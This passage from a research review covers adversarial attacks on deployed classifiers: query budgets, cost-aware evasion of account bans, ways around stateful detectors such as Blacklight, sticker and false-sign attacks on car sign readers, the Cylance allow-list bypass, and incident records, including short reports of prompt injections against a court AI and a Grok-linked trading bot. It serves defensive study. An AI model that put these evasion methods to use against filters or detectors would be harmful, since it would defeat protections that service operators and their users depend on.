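
The new attack's advantage is large with a limit of 50 queries and very small with a limit of 3,000. At the 3,000-query limit, its median was 39 queries, about the same as Square Attack needed with full scores. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, but it suggests that a company gains little protection against untargeted attacks by hiding its scores. Targeted attacks are harder, and Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per picture when they tested them.

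Adversarial training again helped more. With 1,000 queries, the best version of the new attack succeeded on 50.5 per cent of pictures against an adversarially trained ImageNet model and 22.5 per cent against a CIFAR-10 model.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with a budget of 0.05. The version of their attack that adapts its settings to each picture succeeded every time on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90 per cent of the time on Baidu's service and 75 per cent on Tencent's. ADBA's rates, in the same order, were 83, 53, 65 and 33 per cent. The new attack's successful attempts took about 20 queries on average.

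These rates are far above the averages that Mao and colleagues reported for transfer attacks on commercial services, but the attacks were untargeted, and a change of label can be harmless. A service with thousands of overlapping labels might switch from "dog" to "puppy" without being wrong. The results are strong evidence that an outsider can change a commercial model's first answer with little effort, but much weaker evidence that the outsider could make it give an answer they could profit from.

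### Fees and account limits

Fees are rarely a serious obstacle. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) estimates that 121 queries per picture to commercial multimodal models cost about 15 US cents for GPT-5 and 21 cents each for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the GPT-5 price, 100,000 queries would cost about $127.

Their hybrid attack covers random parts of the picture, asks the target three questions about each of 40 covered versions, and uses the changes in the answers to find the parts that affect them most. It then uses substitute models to compute a change to the picture that concentrates on those parts. The success rates were 97 per cent on GPT-5, 85 per cent on Gemini and 70 per cent on Claude, at a lenient similarity threshold of 0.3.

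The attacker may not even need these queries. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy sent the same queries to an open-weight model on their own computer instead, the success rates were only four to six points lower. The test used 100 pairs of pictures, so part of that gap could be chance. Tripling the number of queries to the target raised the success rate by at most two points. An attacker who can build a good transfer attack may therefore have little reason to query the target, especially if the queries could expose them.

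Account limits can hinder an attacker much more than fees do. Salmani and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get explicit pictures past the filter on the social network X. They put X's limit at 2,400 posts a day and assume that X suspends an account after ten violations. In an ordinary label-only attack, about half of the queries fall on the side of the boundary where the filter recognises the picture, so the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts.

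An attack that minimises the total number of queries is a poor choice here. Salmani and colleagues instead minimise

total cost = c × (flagged queries) + 1 × (other queries),

where a flagged query is one that the filter catches, and c is its cost compared with an ordinary one. Suppose that the attacker opens a new account whenever they reach the daily limit or lose the old one. A flagged query then uses up a tenth of an account and any other query 1/2,400 of one, so c is 240. The next table compares three attacks. The query counts in the second row follow an example in the paper, and the other counts are invented for illustration.

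| Attack | Flagged queries | Other queries | Total cost | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 500 | 120,500 | 50 |
| Avoids flags at any price | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,024,000 | 427 |
| Balances the two | 100 | 5,000 | 29,000 | 12 |

The second and third attacks raise the fewest alarms, but the second uses by far the most accounts. Earlier "stealthy" attacks had the same flaw because their designers gave no weight to unflagged queries. An attacker could use fewer accounts by waiting for the limit to reset each day, but the attack would then take more than a year.

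To strike a better balance, Salmani and colleagues changed both parts of the label-only method. Their search for the boundary starts at the end that the filter accepts and tests a point only 1/(c + 1) of the way towards the original picture, instead of the midpoint, so that most tests stay on the accepted side. To estimate a direction, the attack takes random steps from a point slightly inside the accepted region and gives the rare flagged answers more weight. With c = 1,000 and the same total cost, these changes roughly halved the size of the alteration that HopSkipJumpAttack needed on the two networks tested. With c = 2, they sometimes made almost no difference.

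A platform that can't make its model more robust can still defend itself by raising c in the formula, for instance by suspending accounts sooner or making new ones harder to open. This works only if the platform controls the queries, so it doesn't hinder someone who tests files on their own copy of an antivirus product.

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

An attack's queries are often nearly identical, so a hundred of them together look suspicious even though each one alone may look like an ordinary picture. Stateful detectors look for this similarity by storing a compact record of past queries and comparing each new one with it. Blacklight, a well-known example, computes short fingerprints of many small parts of each picture and raises an alarm if too many of them match an earlier picture's. If the operator keeps one record for all accounts, spreading the queries over several accounts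 doesn't help the attacker. After an alarm, the operator can ban accounts, investigate the queries or report them to the authorities.

But harmless customers also send similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of surveillance cameras, which can produce long runs of almost identical frames. A detector that relies on similarity alone may mistake these for an attack, and relaxing its threshold to avoid false alarms makes evasion easier.

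They add a second check. The first stage collects groups of similar queries, and the second examines how the model's scores change from one query to the next. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern over time. The operator can see this pattern even if customers receive only labels. In tests against several common attacks, the detector found up to 100 per cent of the attack sequences and had a false-alarm rate of at most 6 per cent. The corresponding figures for a leading earlier detector were 97 and 42 per cent.

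A false-alarm rate of 6 per cent would still be high on a busy service. If one sequence in 10,000 were an attack, the operator would investigate about 600 harmless customers for every attacker. Lee and colleagues also expect a harmless camera's scores to be independent from frame to frame. That seems doubtful when a person walks slowly across the picture, because the scores would then change gradually too.

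Attackers have adapted as well. Detectors approximate similarity because exact comparisons would take too long, so they can treat two similar pictures as very different. Lee and colleagues exploited this to defeat Blacklight, and they cite other published attacks that also evade it. Liu and colleagues tested a modified version of their attack against Blacklight with a limit of 100 queries. Blacklight never flagged it, and it succeeded on up to 43 per cent of pictures. Blacklight caught five of the six older attacks every time and the sixth 95 per cent of the time. Stateful detection is therefore useful against known methods, but it may not stop an attacker who has studied the detector.

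### A contest scored by queries

Most studies of query attacks measure the attacker's effort by the number of queries. A 2021 contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues analysed with data from the organisers, suggests that this measure can be misleading. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the pages' code so that seven detectors no longer recognised them, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. For each page, a detector returned the probability that the page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as a success. The ranking depended first on the number of successes and then on the number of queries.

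Four teams achieved the perfect score of 70.

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

Checking all ten pages against all seven detectors once takes 70 queries, so the winners made fewer queries than five such checks would take. The third-placed attack used almost twice as many queries as theirs, and the fourth-placed attack used 31 times as many.

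Ranking the contestants by time gives a quite different order. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished after 12 days. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. If everyone had worked every day, that would be 84 person-days against 12, but nobody recorded the hours. The winners made their first submission only on day 31, so they may have spent much of the contest waiting to see what others did. The fourth team probably automated most of its work, so its 9,982 queries may have taken the least human effort of all.

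The contestants also learned from one another. From day 12 the leader board showed that 608 queries were enough, so anyone who wanted to win had to use fewer. The winners had considered building a substitute model from the detectors' answers, but this would have taken too many queries. Instead, they relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The rules penalized queries but not time, so the winners worked longer to reduce the number of queries they needed.

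Outside a contest, queries are often cheaper than an expert's time. At the GPT-5 price, using 39 queries instead of 100 saves about eight cents, far less than an hour of an expert's time costs. An attacker limited only by fees would do better to let a crude program run for longer, as the fourth team probably did. Saving queries is worth an expert's effort mainly where each one might lose the attacker an account or alert the operator.

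## Why fooling the model may not fool the system

Most attack success rates measure how often a model gives the wrong output for the input it receives. The phishing contest, for example, counted a page as a success once it fooled a detector, whether or not a real victim would then have seen it. But a product fails only when the whole system does the wrong thing, such as when a car shows no warning of a stop sign or a mail service delivers a fraudulent message.

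Some altered inputs never reach a model. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of network intrusion detectors that first compare traffic with a list of known attacks and handle any match without machine learning. A product can also fail when its model is right. Many products shrink a picture before classifying it, and one research team prepared pictures that turned into different ones when shrunk. The model correctly labelled the picture it received, but the product's answer was wrong for the picture the attacker sent.

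Ordinary processing can also undo an attack by accident. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of cats until a laboratory classifier labelled them "dog", then compressed them as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads. They counted a picture as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. Of the pictures made with SimBA, 2 per cent survived, as did 15 per cent of those made with Square Attack. The researchers' own attack, which blurs its changes so that compression removes less of them, had a survival rate of 19 per cent.

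That test is strict, since the model's confidence may drop by more than that and the model may still label the picture a dog. If a service compresses every upload, a query attack gets its feedback from compressed pictures and can adapt to them. Compression is a bigger obstacle when the attacker prepares a picture against the model directly and then delivers it by a route that compresses it.

### Stickers on signs, tested on four cars

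The traffic-sign study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough comparison of models with products. They tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, anonymized as C1 to C4. C1 read only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 read both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the researchers tried three published attacks, each built separately on each of two substitute models, for a total of 30 combinations.

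Each attack used printed stickers to hide a real sign from the car. The researchers drove past every altered sign three times, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
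| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred to other models. But the two combinations that worked succeeded in all three runs, so the success rate for one function of one car was 100 per cent.

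The laboratory transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. One of the two successful attacks had a transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent in its original paper. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although it had fooled an unidentified commercial car in earlier work.

The 6.67 per cent figure is rough, because it would be zero without C2 and could have been higher with a different choice of cars. Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time, since one that succeeds on half of all drives would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The two averages also measure different things, as the earlier papers mostly counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

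### Cars that remember signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a normal sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. Object tracking, a common way to carry a detection from one video frame to the next, usually keeps the detection for at most three seconds. These cars instead stored the sign and its position until they had passed it.

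With such a memory, a single detection anywhere on the approach is enough. Suppose that the car has m separate moments at which it could detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign with probability p at each moment has to succeed at all of them:

chance of hiding the sign = pᵐ.

An attack that makes a false sign appear with probability q at each moment has to succeed only once:

chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

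If a system remembers every sign it detects, a hiding attack must work at every moment, but a false-sign attack has to work only once. Over 20 independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds on only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of drives. A false-sign attack that works 10 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

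Both formulas assume that the moments are independent, but consecutive video frames look nearly alike, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If the outcomes at all 20 moments were always identical, the two success rates would stay at 90 and 10 per cent. The true rates lie somewhere between these and the rates the formulas give.

The number of moments also depends on the car's speed. Wang and colleagues assume two to five at normal speeds, because a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars needed no more than one second to store it. Their test drives started about 50 metres from the sign and kept to the parking structure's 5 mph limit. A car takes 22 seconds to cover that distance at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. With one moment per second, a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time would succeed on about 10 per cent of drives at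 5 mph and 66 per cent at 30 mph. Stickers may therefore hide a sign more often on a real road than they did in the tests, although motion blur and other effects of speed could make the attack less effective.

An attack's success also varies with distance, so the researchers measured it over six stretches of road and combined the results using a version of the formulas. Even with full access to the model, one attack hid a stop sign in only 3 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 89 per cent within five metres. Its average success rate was 47.5 per cent, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 5.2 per cent.

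They then compared a hiding attack and a false-sign attack from the same earlier paper. The hiding attack looked better when judged by single frames. But over a whole approach to the sign, the estimated success rates for attacks transferred to six other models were 12.4 per cent for hiding a sign and 64.2 per cent for showing a false one.

However, the memory cannot explain all the failures. None of the six combinations worked on C1, even though it showed no sign of having a memory. Two attacks worked on C2 despite its memory. The cars' models may differ too much from the public models the researchers used to build the attacks.

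### False signs, lanes and drones

Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the cars. A later paper, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), did so by testing an attack called DiffSign on commercial sign-recognition systems from two leading car brands. The researchers drove past each false sign ten times and cleared the system's memory between runs. The car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97 per cent of all runs.

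This result matches the arithmetic, and it is good evidence that a commercial car can be easy to fool when the attacker needs only one detection. It does not isolate the effect of the memory, because both the attack and the goal were different. The measured result was a sign appearing on a screen, and whether the car would then brake depends on what else the manufacturer has connected to the sign reader.

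Evidence on the later stages of a driving system is mixed too. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70 per cent of objects could still have no effect on a complete driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control. It also cites an attack on lane-centring systems, which keep a car in the middle of its lane. Patterns on the road surface made the car leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

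Another attack that affected a whole product targeted drones that follow a person by camera. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a pattern printed on an umbrella to draw the drone so close to the person holding it that someone could catch the drone or it could crash. *FlyTrap* tested the attack in flight, with the drone reacting to its own camera, and the targets included commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. A tracking drone continually adjusts its position to what its camera detects, so a lasting error in the model changes where it flies.

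### Voice assistants and a face-recognition camera

Attacks on speech have to work even after the audio is played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. AudioShield, the method in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), is meant to protect privacy by altering recorded speech so that software transcribes it wrongly but people can still follow it. When the researchers sent the altered recordings directly to four commercial transcription services, an average of 82 per cent of the transcripts had at least half of their characters wrong.

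They then played ten altered recordings to three voice assistants in a room. The table shows how many of the ten succeeded at each distance.

| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Apple Siri | 10 | 10 | 8 |

AudioShield succeeded in 62 of 90 cases, and the best of three older methods in 41. These figures overstate how often a single playback would succeed with any of the methods, because the researchers played each recording three times and kept the best result. Room noise also caused some of the errors. One older method did better against Google Assistant at 20 centimetres than at 10, and the researchers attribute such cases to background noise garbling more words.

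Another older method scored zero on Alexa at every distance because its recordings were so noisy that Alexa returned no text, which the researchers counted as a failure. A speaker who wants privacy might be just as happy with no transcript. Even AudioShield's successes would be useless to an impostor who wants the assistant to carry out a command, because the wrong words they produced were not ones the impostor chose.

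Results for face recognition are similar. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face-recognition camera as a black box. They computed patterns using three public models, and volunteers displayed them on a smartphone held near the mouth. The better version of the attack stopped the camera from recognising an enrolled person in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for three older attacks. The camera still detected a face, and a blank screen or random pattern did not produce the effect, so the attack did not work merely because the phone covered part of the face.

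The attack was tested on only five volunteers with one camera, and it could not make anyone pass for somebody else, so at a locked door it would only keep the attacker outside. It could help a person on a watch list avoid recognition, but if that person had to get past several cameras, the attack would have to work every time, as would a sticker that hides a road sign. If the attack had a 56 per cent chance of working at each of three cameras, and the outcomes were independent, it would work at all three only 18 per cent of the time.

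### Facebook's four layers

Online services can surround a model with checks that have nothing to do with the content of a picture. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook filtered spam and banned material in 2022. Someone who wanted to post a pornographic picture with a link had to get past four layers:

1. **Automation.** Is a script or bot performing the action? This layer blocks rapid, repeated queries.
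2. **Access.** Did the user obtain permission to post legitimately, or is the account fake or stolen?
3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like a normal user's, in its contacts, its mix of actions and its speed?
4. **Application.** Is the content itself banned? Deep networks that detect nudity or hate speech mostly work here.

A query attack needs many answers from the fourth layer, but the first layer is designed to block that kind of traffic. The answers are also unreliable. A blocked user usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, or ask the user to solve a puzzle or wait, and the same post can get different responses at different times.

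The automation layer can seriously disrupt the halving search in a label-only attack. If it blocks a picture that the nudity detector would have accepted, the attack program records a rejection and continues searching in the wrong half. Every later query in that search is then wasted. The attacker could repeat each query and take the most common answer, but the extra traffic would make the program easier to detect.

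The layers also share information. If a check for fake accounts finds an account suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook can allow that account fewer actions. In the cost formula for flagged queries, this raises the cost of ordinary queries too.

The first three layers do much less against a transfer attack. An attacker who prepares one picture on a substitute model and posts it once from a genuine account looks like any other user, so only the content check remains. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations reaching this layer to be small in scale and come from real users. They explain why a large query attack would be difficult on Facebook, but they give no success rates for any layer, so their description doesn't show how often a single altered picture would get through.

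### A malware detector that any buyer could study

Extra components can also make a product easier to attack. Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify programs as harmful or harmless. The company had added an allow-list to recognise trusted programs, including a video game. SC Media, a security news outlet, suggests that this may have been to avoid false alarms. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding text copied from the game to the end of a malicious file could make the file look harmless. The product scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign, and one malicious program's score rose from −852 to +999.

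The attacker did not have to rewrite the malware, and the addition did not affect how it ran. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers reported success on about 85 per cent of the malicious files they tested, while Cylance reported 50 per cent in its own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with several files would probably soon find one that worked.

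Raff and colleagues stress that Cylance sold its software to home users, so anyone could buy a copy and work out how the allow-list operated. They consider the attack a rediscovery of the old trick of adding harmless words to spam. The attack required no gradient, only knowledge of which features the product treated as safe. They think this is one of the few cases in which a robust model is among the only workable defences.

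Cylance released a patch within three days of learning about the problem. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published trick but thought that attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It advised customers to add another layer of detection, for instance on their mail server, so that a file that fools the antivirus program might still not reach the victim's computer.

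### A spam filter copied through its own scores

The mail-security company Proofpoint unintentionally gave outsiders access to its spam filter's scores. The filter wrote them into each email's header, a block of technical information that most readers never look at. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, a customer's mail system could return the message with the scores still attached. Researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the scoring model on them, and used the copy to learn what kinds of email would score well.

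Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) acknowledged that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 on a standard scale of 0 to 10. The copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and separate tools handled viruses and other malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy could soon be out of date. The vast majority of customers also used a second spam engine, which adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient.

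These are good reasons to expect that many emails designed to fool the copy would still have failed. Raff and colleagues accept the company's argument and consider the whole system low-risk. But the attack did not test the combined filter, and Proofpoint's response gives no figures for how many altered emails the filter would have stopped. Customers who relied on the older engine alone had less protection. Proofpoint advised all customers to reject mail to invalid addresses before it could bounce, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

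## What attackers have been found to do

Security researchers discovered the weaknesses in the Cylance and Proofpoint filters and reported them to the companies. Much less is known about what criminals do to neural networks. The most detailed evidence comes from one security company's logs, which show that phishers tried to fool image classifiers with blurred, cropped and restyled logos. The attackers in a large fraud against a face check needed only stolen photographs and deepfakes. Many practitioners therefore treat adversarial examples as a low priority. But computed attacks could be missing from the records because they are rare or because nobody recognises and reports them.

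### Phishing pages in a detector's logs

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a leading security company whether it came across adversarial examples in its daily work. The company's phishing detector combines the outputs of several image classifiers into a score. Among other things, the classifiers identify logos, compare a page with known sites and look for login forms. The detector blocks or allows most pages automatically, but sends a page to human analysts when the score is inconclusive. Those pages seemed a good place to look for inputs designed to confuse the classifiers.

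The researchers restricted their search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after viewing 4,600 pages. The detector was uncertain about the discarded pages for ordinary reasons. For example, some showed a new logo missing from the training data, and others imitated a site such as Netflix that keeps changing its background.

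| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate or tiled forms and images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking mostly target the company name inside a logo, so that text-recognition software misreads it. Other pages misspelt a telltale word, as in "Passwrd". None of these tricks requires computing a model's gradients, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

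The tricks worked only partly. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, lists the study as a real incident. According to that entry, the pages with altered logos got past the model that detects visual similarity to a brand, but other components of the detector caught them.

Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim proof that no phisher computed a gradient, and write that one would have to ask the attacker to be certain. They base their conclusion partly on economics, since a phisher who can succeed with a blurred logo has little reason to use anything more elaborate. This inference about motives is plausible, but the screenshots do not show why a phisher chose a method.

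The result is also limited because the study drew its pages from the queue for analysts. A completely successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never enter that queue. Attackers have good reason to aim for this. The study is therefore weak evidence about completely successful attacks, though it is good evidence about partly successful ones.

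Even within the queue, a review of 100 pages could miss computed changes. Suppose the pages were a random sample of the evasive pages and the reviewers could always recognise a computed change. If 3 per cent of evasive pages contained one, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the true share would probably be below 3 per cent. If the reviewers could recognise only one computed change in ten, by the same reasoning the share could be as high as 30 per cent.

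### Incident databases in 2022 and 2026

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The database has since grown a great deal, mostly with other kinds of incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July into ten themes. The largest were scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence, with 25. None of the ten themes is specifically about inputs altered to fool a classifier. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify reported incidents. It tags about half as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is generating deepfake videos.

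A few of the new entries do describe people deceiving a deployed system:

- In April 2026, fraudsters in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's record in Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme.
- In May, somebody reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.
- The same month, a user of X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that induced a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

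The second and third cases are prompt injections, in which an attacker writes instructions that a language model follows. A prompt injection can have the same result as an altered picture, but anyone who can write a sentence can attempt one. As companies give language models control of money and documents, attackers gain another simple alternative to adversarial examples.

MITRE's catalogue is more useful here because it rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. As of July 2026, MITRE rated the ways of making adversarial inputs as follows.

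| Technique | Rating |
|---|---|
| Computing the change with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Computing the change from the model's answers | Demonstrated |
| Computing the change on a substitute model | Demonstrated |
| Changing the input by hand | Realized |

This closely matches the phishing study but does not independently confirm it, because that study is one of the incidents in the catalogue. MITRE also uses some terms more broadly than researchers usually do. Its *Evade AI Model* category includes deepfakes that pass a biometric check as well as altered inputs. One such deepfake incident involves ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that forges identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. Readers can therefore learn little about adversarial examples from the number of "evasion" incidents alone.

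The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025, and EC-Council, a training company, reported 57 in 2026. Its focus has also shifted towards language models and AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists wider coverage of these systems among the project's main recent achievements. Because contributors are concentrating on them, a lack of new cases involving image classifiers would be weak evidence that attackers had lost interest in image classifiers.

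### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world or practical attacks on machine learning. Most came from MITRE's list, and the rest came from well-known research papers. For each, they asked whether the attacker had an easier alternative, whether the attack would have achieved a realistic goal, and whether ordinary security measures could have stopped it.

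| Case | Who did it | Raff and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware filter | Security researchers | A real weakness; a robust model is one of the few defences |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Security researchers | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Copying a translation service through queries | Academics | Covered one language pair out of more than 5,000 |
| Exposed code and training data of a face-recognition service | A third party, who reported it | A basic security lapse that could have allowed white-box attacks |
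| Sticker on a hat to avoid face recognition | Academics | Conspicuous, and easy to crop out |
| Sound that fools a speaker check | Academics | Accepting only registered phones would stop most attempts |
| Copying of Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google; Microsoft denied it | Little or no effect on Google's market position |
| Chinese tax office's face check | Criminals | Fingerprints or in-person registration would have been safer |

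The $77 million tax office fraud is the only one of the eight cases in which criminals clearly profited. The office used face recognition to validate invoices before paying them. The thieves used deepfakes to make stolen photographs respond as a live person would, which let them invoice the government under other people's identities. The face recognition may have worked as designed, since the photographs did show the people the thieves were impersonating.

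The review warns persuasively against assuming that every published demonstration will lead to a real crime. For example, copying an entire translation service would mean repeating the attack for thousands of language pairs and collecting new sentences for each language, which might take as much work as building a service from scratch.

The cases that Raff and colleagues collected are less useful as a guide to how often attacks occur. They left out cases in which people fooled a model without using machine learning, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and cases with no detailed account elsewhere. A criminal might also be able to repeat an attack that academics carried out without malice. Raff and colleagues found clear reasons for criminals to attack products like Cylance's, though perhaps nobody has confirmed such an attack.

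### From "rarely seen" to "low risk"

Someone who concludes from these records that adversarial examples pose little risk needs four premises:

1. If attackers often used computed adversarial examples, victims would recognise some of them.
2. Victims would make the attacks public, and databases would list them.
3. The databases list almost none, so attackers rarely use them.
4. Attackers will continue to prefer simpler methods.

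The weakness of the first two is easiest to see with numbers. If n attacks take place, victims recognise a share r of them, and a share s of the recognised ones reaches a database, the expected number of entries is

n × r × s.

Suppose, for illustration, that victims recognise one attack in 20 and that one recognised attack in ten becomes public. A database would then gain, on average, one entry for every 200 attacks. After 200 attacks, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that it was empty. An empty database would be surprising only after about 600 attacks, when that chance falls to 5 per cent.

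Nobody has measured r, but it is probably low. A change of 8/255 per pixel value may go unnoticed, whereas a blurred logo is obvious to anyone who looks. An analyst who notices that a classifier mislabelled an ordinary-looking picture will often assume that the classifier made a mistake. In a poster on their study, Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples afterwards. They also acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

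Few companies are looking for attacks on their models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning developers said they had never thought about securing their models. In a survey of 28 companies cited by Raff and colleagues, only six were ready to assign staff to make models robust.

The phishing study is direct evidence that public records miss attacks on classifiers. It found 100 evasive pages in half of one company's queue for a single month. At about the same time, the two searches of the worldwide AI Incident Database produced eight results at most. MITRE added the pages to its catalogue as a single incident in September 2025, three years after they appeared. The pages would probably never have become public if the company had not let researchers see its logs.

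The databases also depend heavily on the press. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The OECD builds its list of about 19,565 incidents and hazards from news articles. A person who loses savings to a deepfake knows that something has happened and can tell the police or a journalist. When a filter lets through a harmful file, there may be no victim who knows that a model was involved. This difference may partly explain why deepfakes predominate in the records.

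Which incidents get recorded depends heavily on where people look. After noticing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, and he warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search of security companies' logs might produce a cluster of evasion attacks.

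The third premise is therefore uncertain, though it could still be true. The missing reports could describe more blurred logos, computed changes, or both. The phishing study and MITRE's ratings still support the view that attackers mostly use simple methods, because everyone who has looked closely has found simple methods.

### Will simple tricks continue to suffice?

The fourth premise is about the future, and its main support is economic. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in an online discussion in 2022 that there was no reason to give adversarial examples priority because so many existing attacks got past detection. He added that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark on them, rather than computing an adversarial example.

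Berlin's second point also suggests that the situation could change quickly, because a criminal needs to build a tool for computing adversarial examples only once and can then sell it to people who do not understand how it works. ProKYC is evidence of a market for tools that defeat face checks, and AVCheck, the malware-testing service that US authorities shut down, suggests that criminals will use a shared service to test their work against detectors. Neither is known to have involved gradients. If someone did start selling a reliable tool that used them, the rarity of such attacks so far would be a poor guide to how many people would use it.

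Raff and colleagues argue that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its model's accuracy, adversarial attacks will eventually replace simple methods as the easiest way in. Their reasoning is sound, but they give no date and no example of a criminal who has switched to adversarial attacks. When a company blocks one simple trick, attackers may just move to another. Even the winners of the 2021 phishing contest relied on their knowledge of web pages.

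A simple trick can also fail from the start if a person examines the input. A phisher can use a blurred logo because a hurried visitor may not notice it. But a merchant who wants to mislead a shopping agent still needs an attractive product picture for human customers, and a clinic cannot send an insurer a visibly doctored photograph of a mole. A faint, computed change is useful in these cases because people are less likely to notice it. The phishing study could not show this advantage because phishers had little need of it.

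AI agents could weaken the economic argument by supplying the expertise attackers lack. There is now evidence of this kind of help in ordinary hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied a year of real operations in which attackers had used AI, and questions whether an attacker's technical sophistication is still a good measure of the danger. The October additions in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Atherton's list includes a ransomware operation driven by a language model and an AI-assisted break-in to a company's cloud account for extortion.

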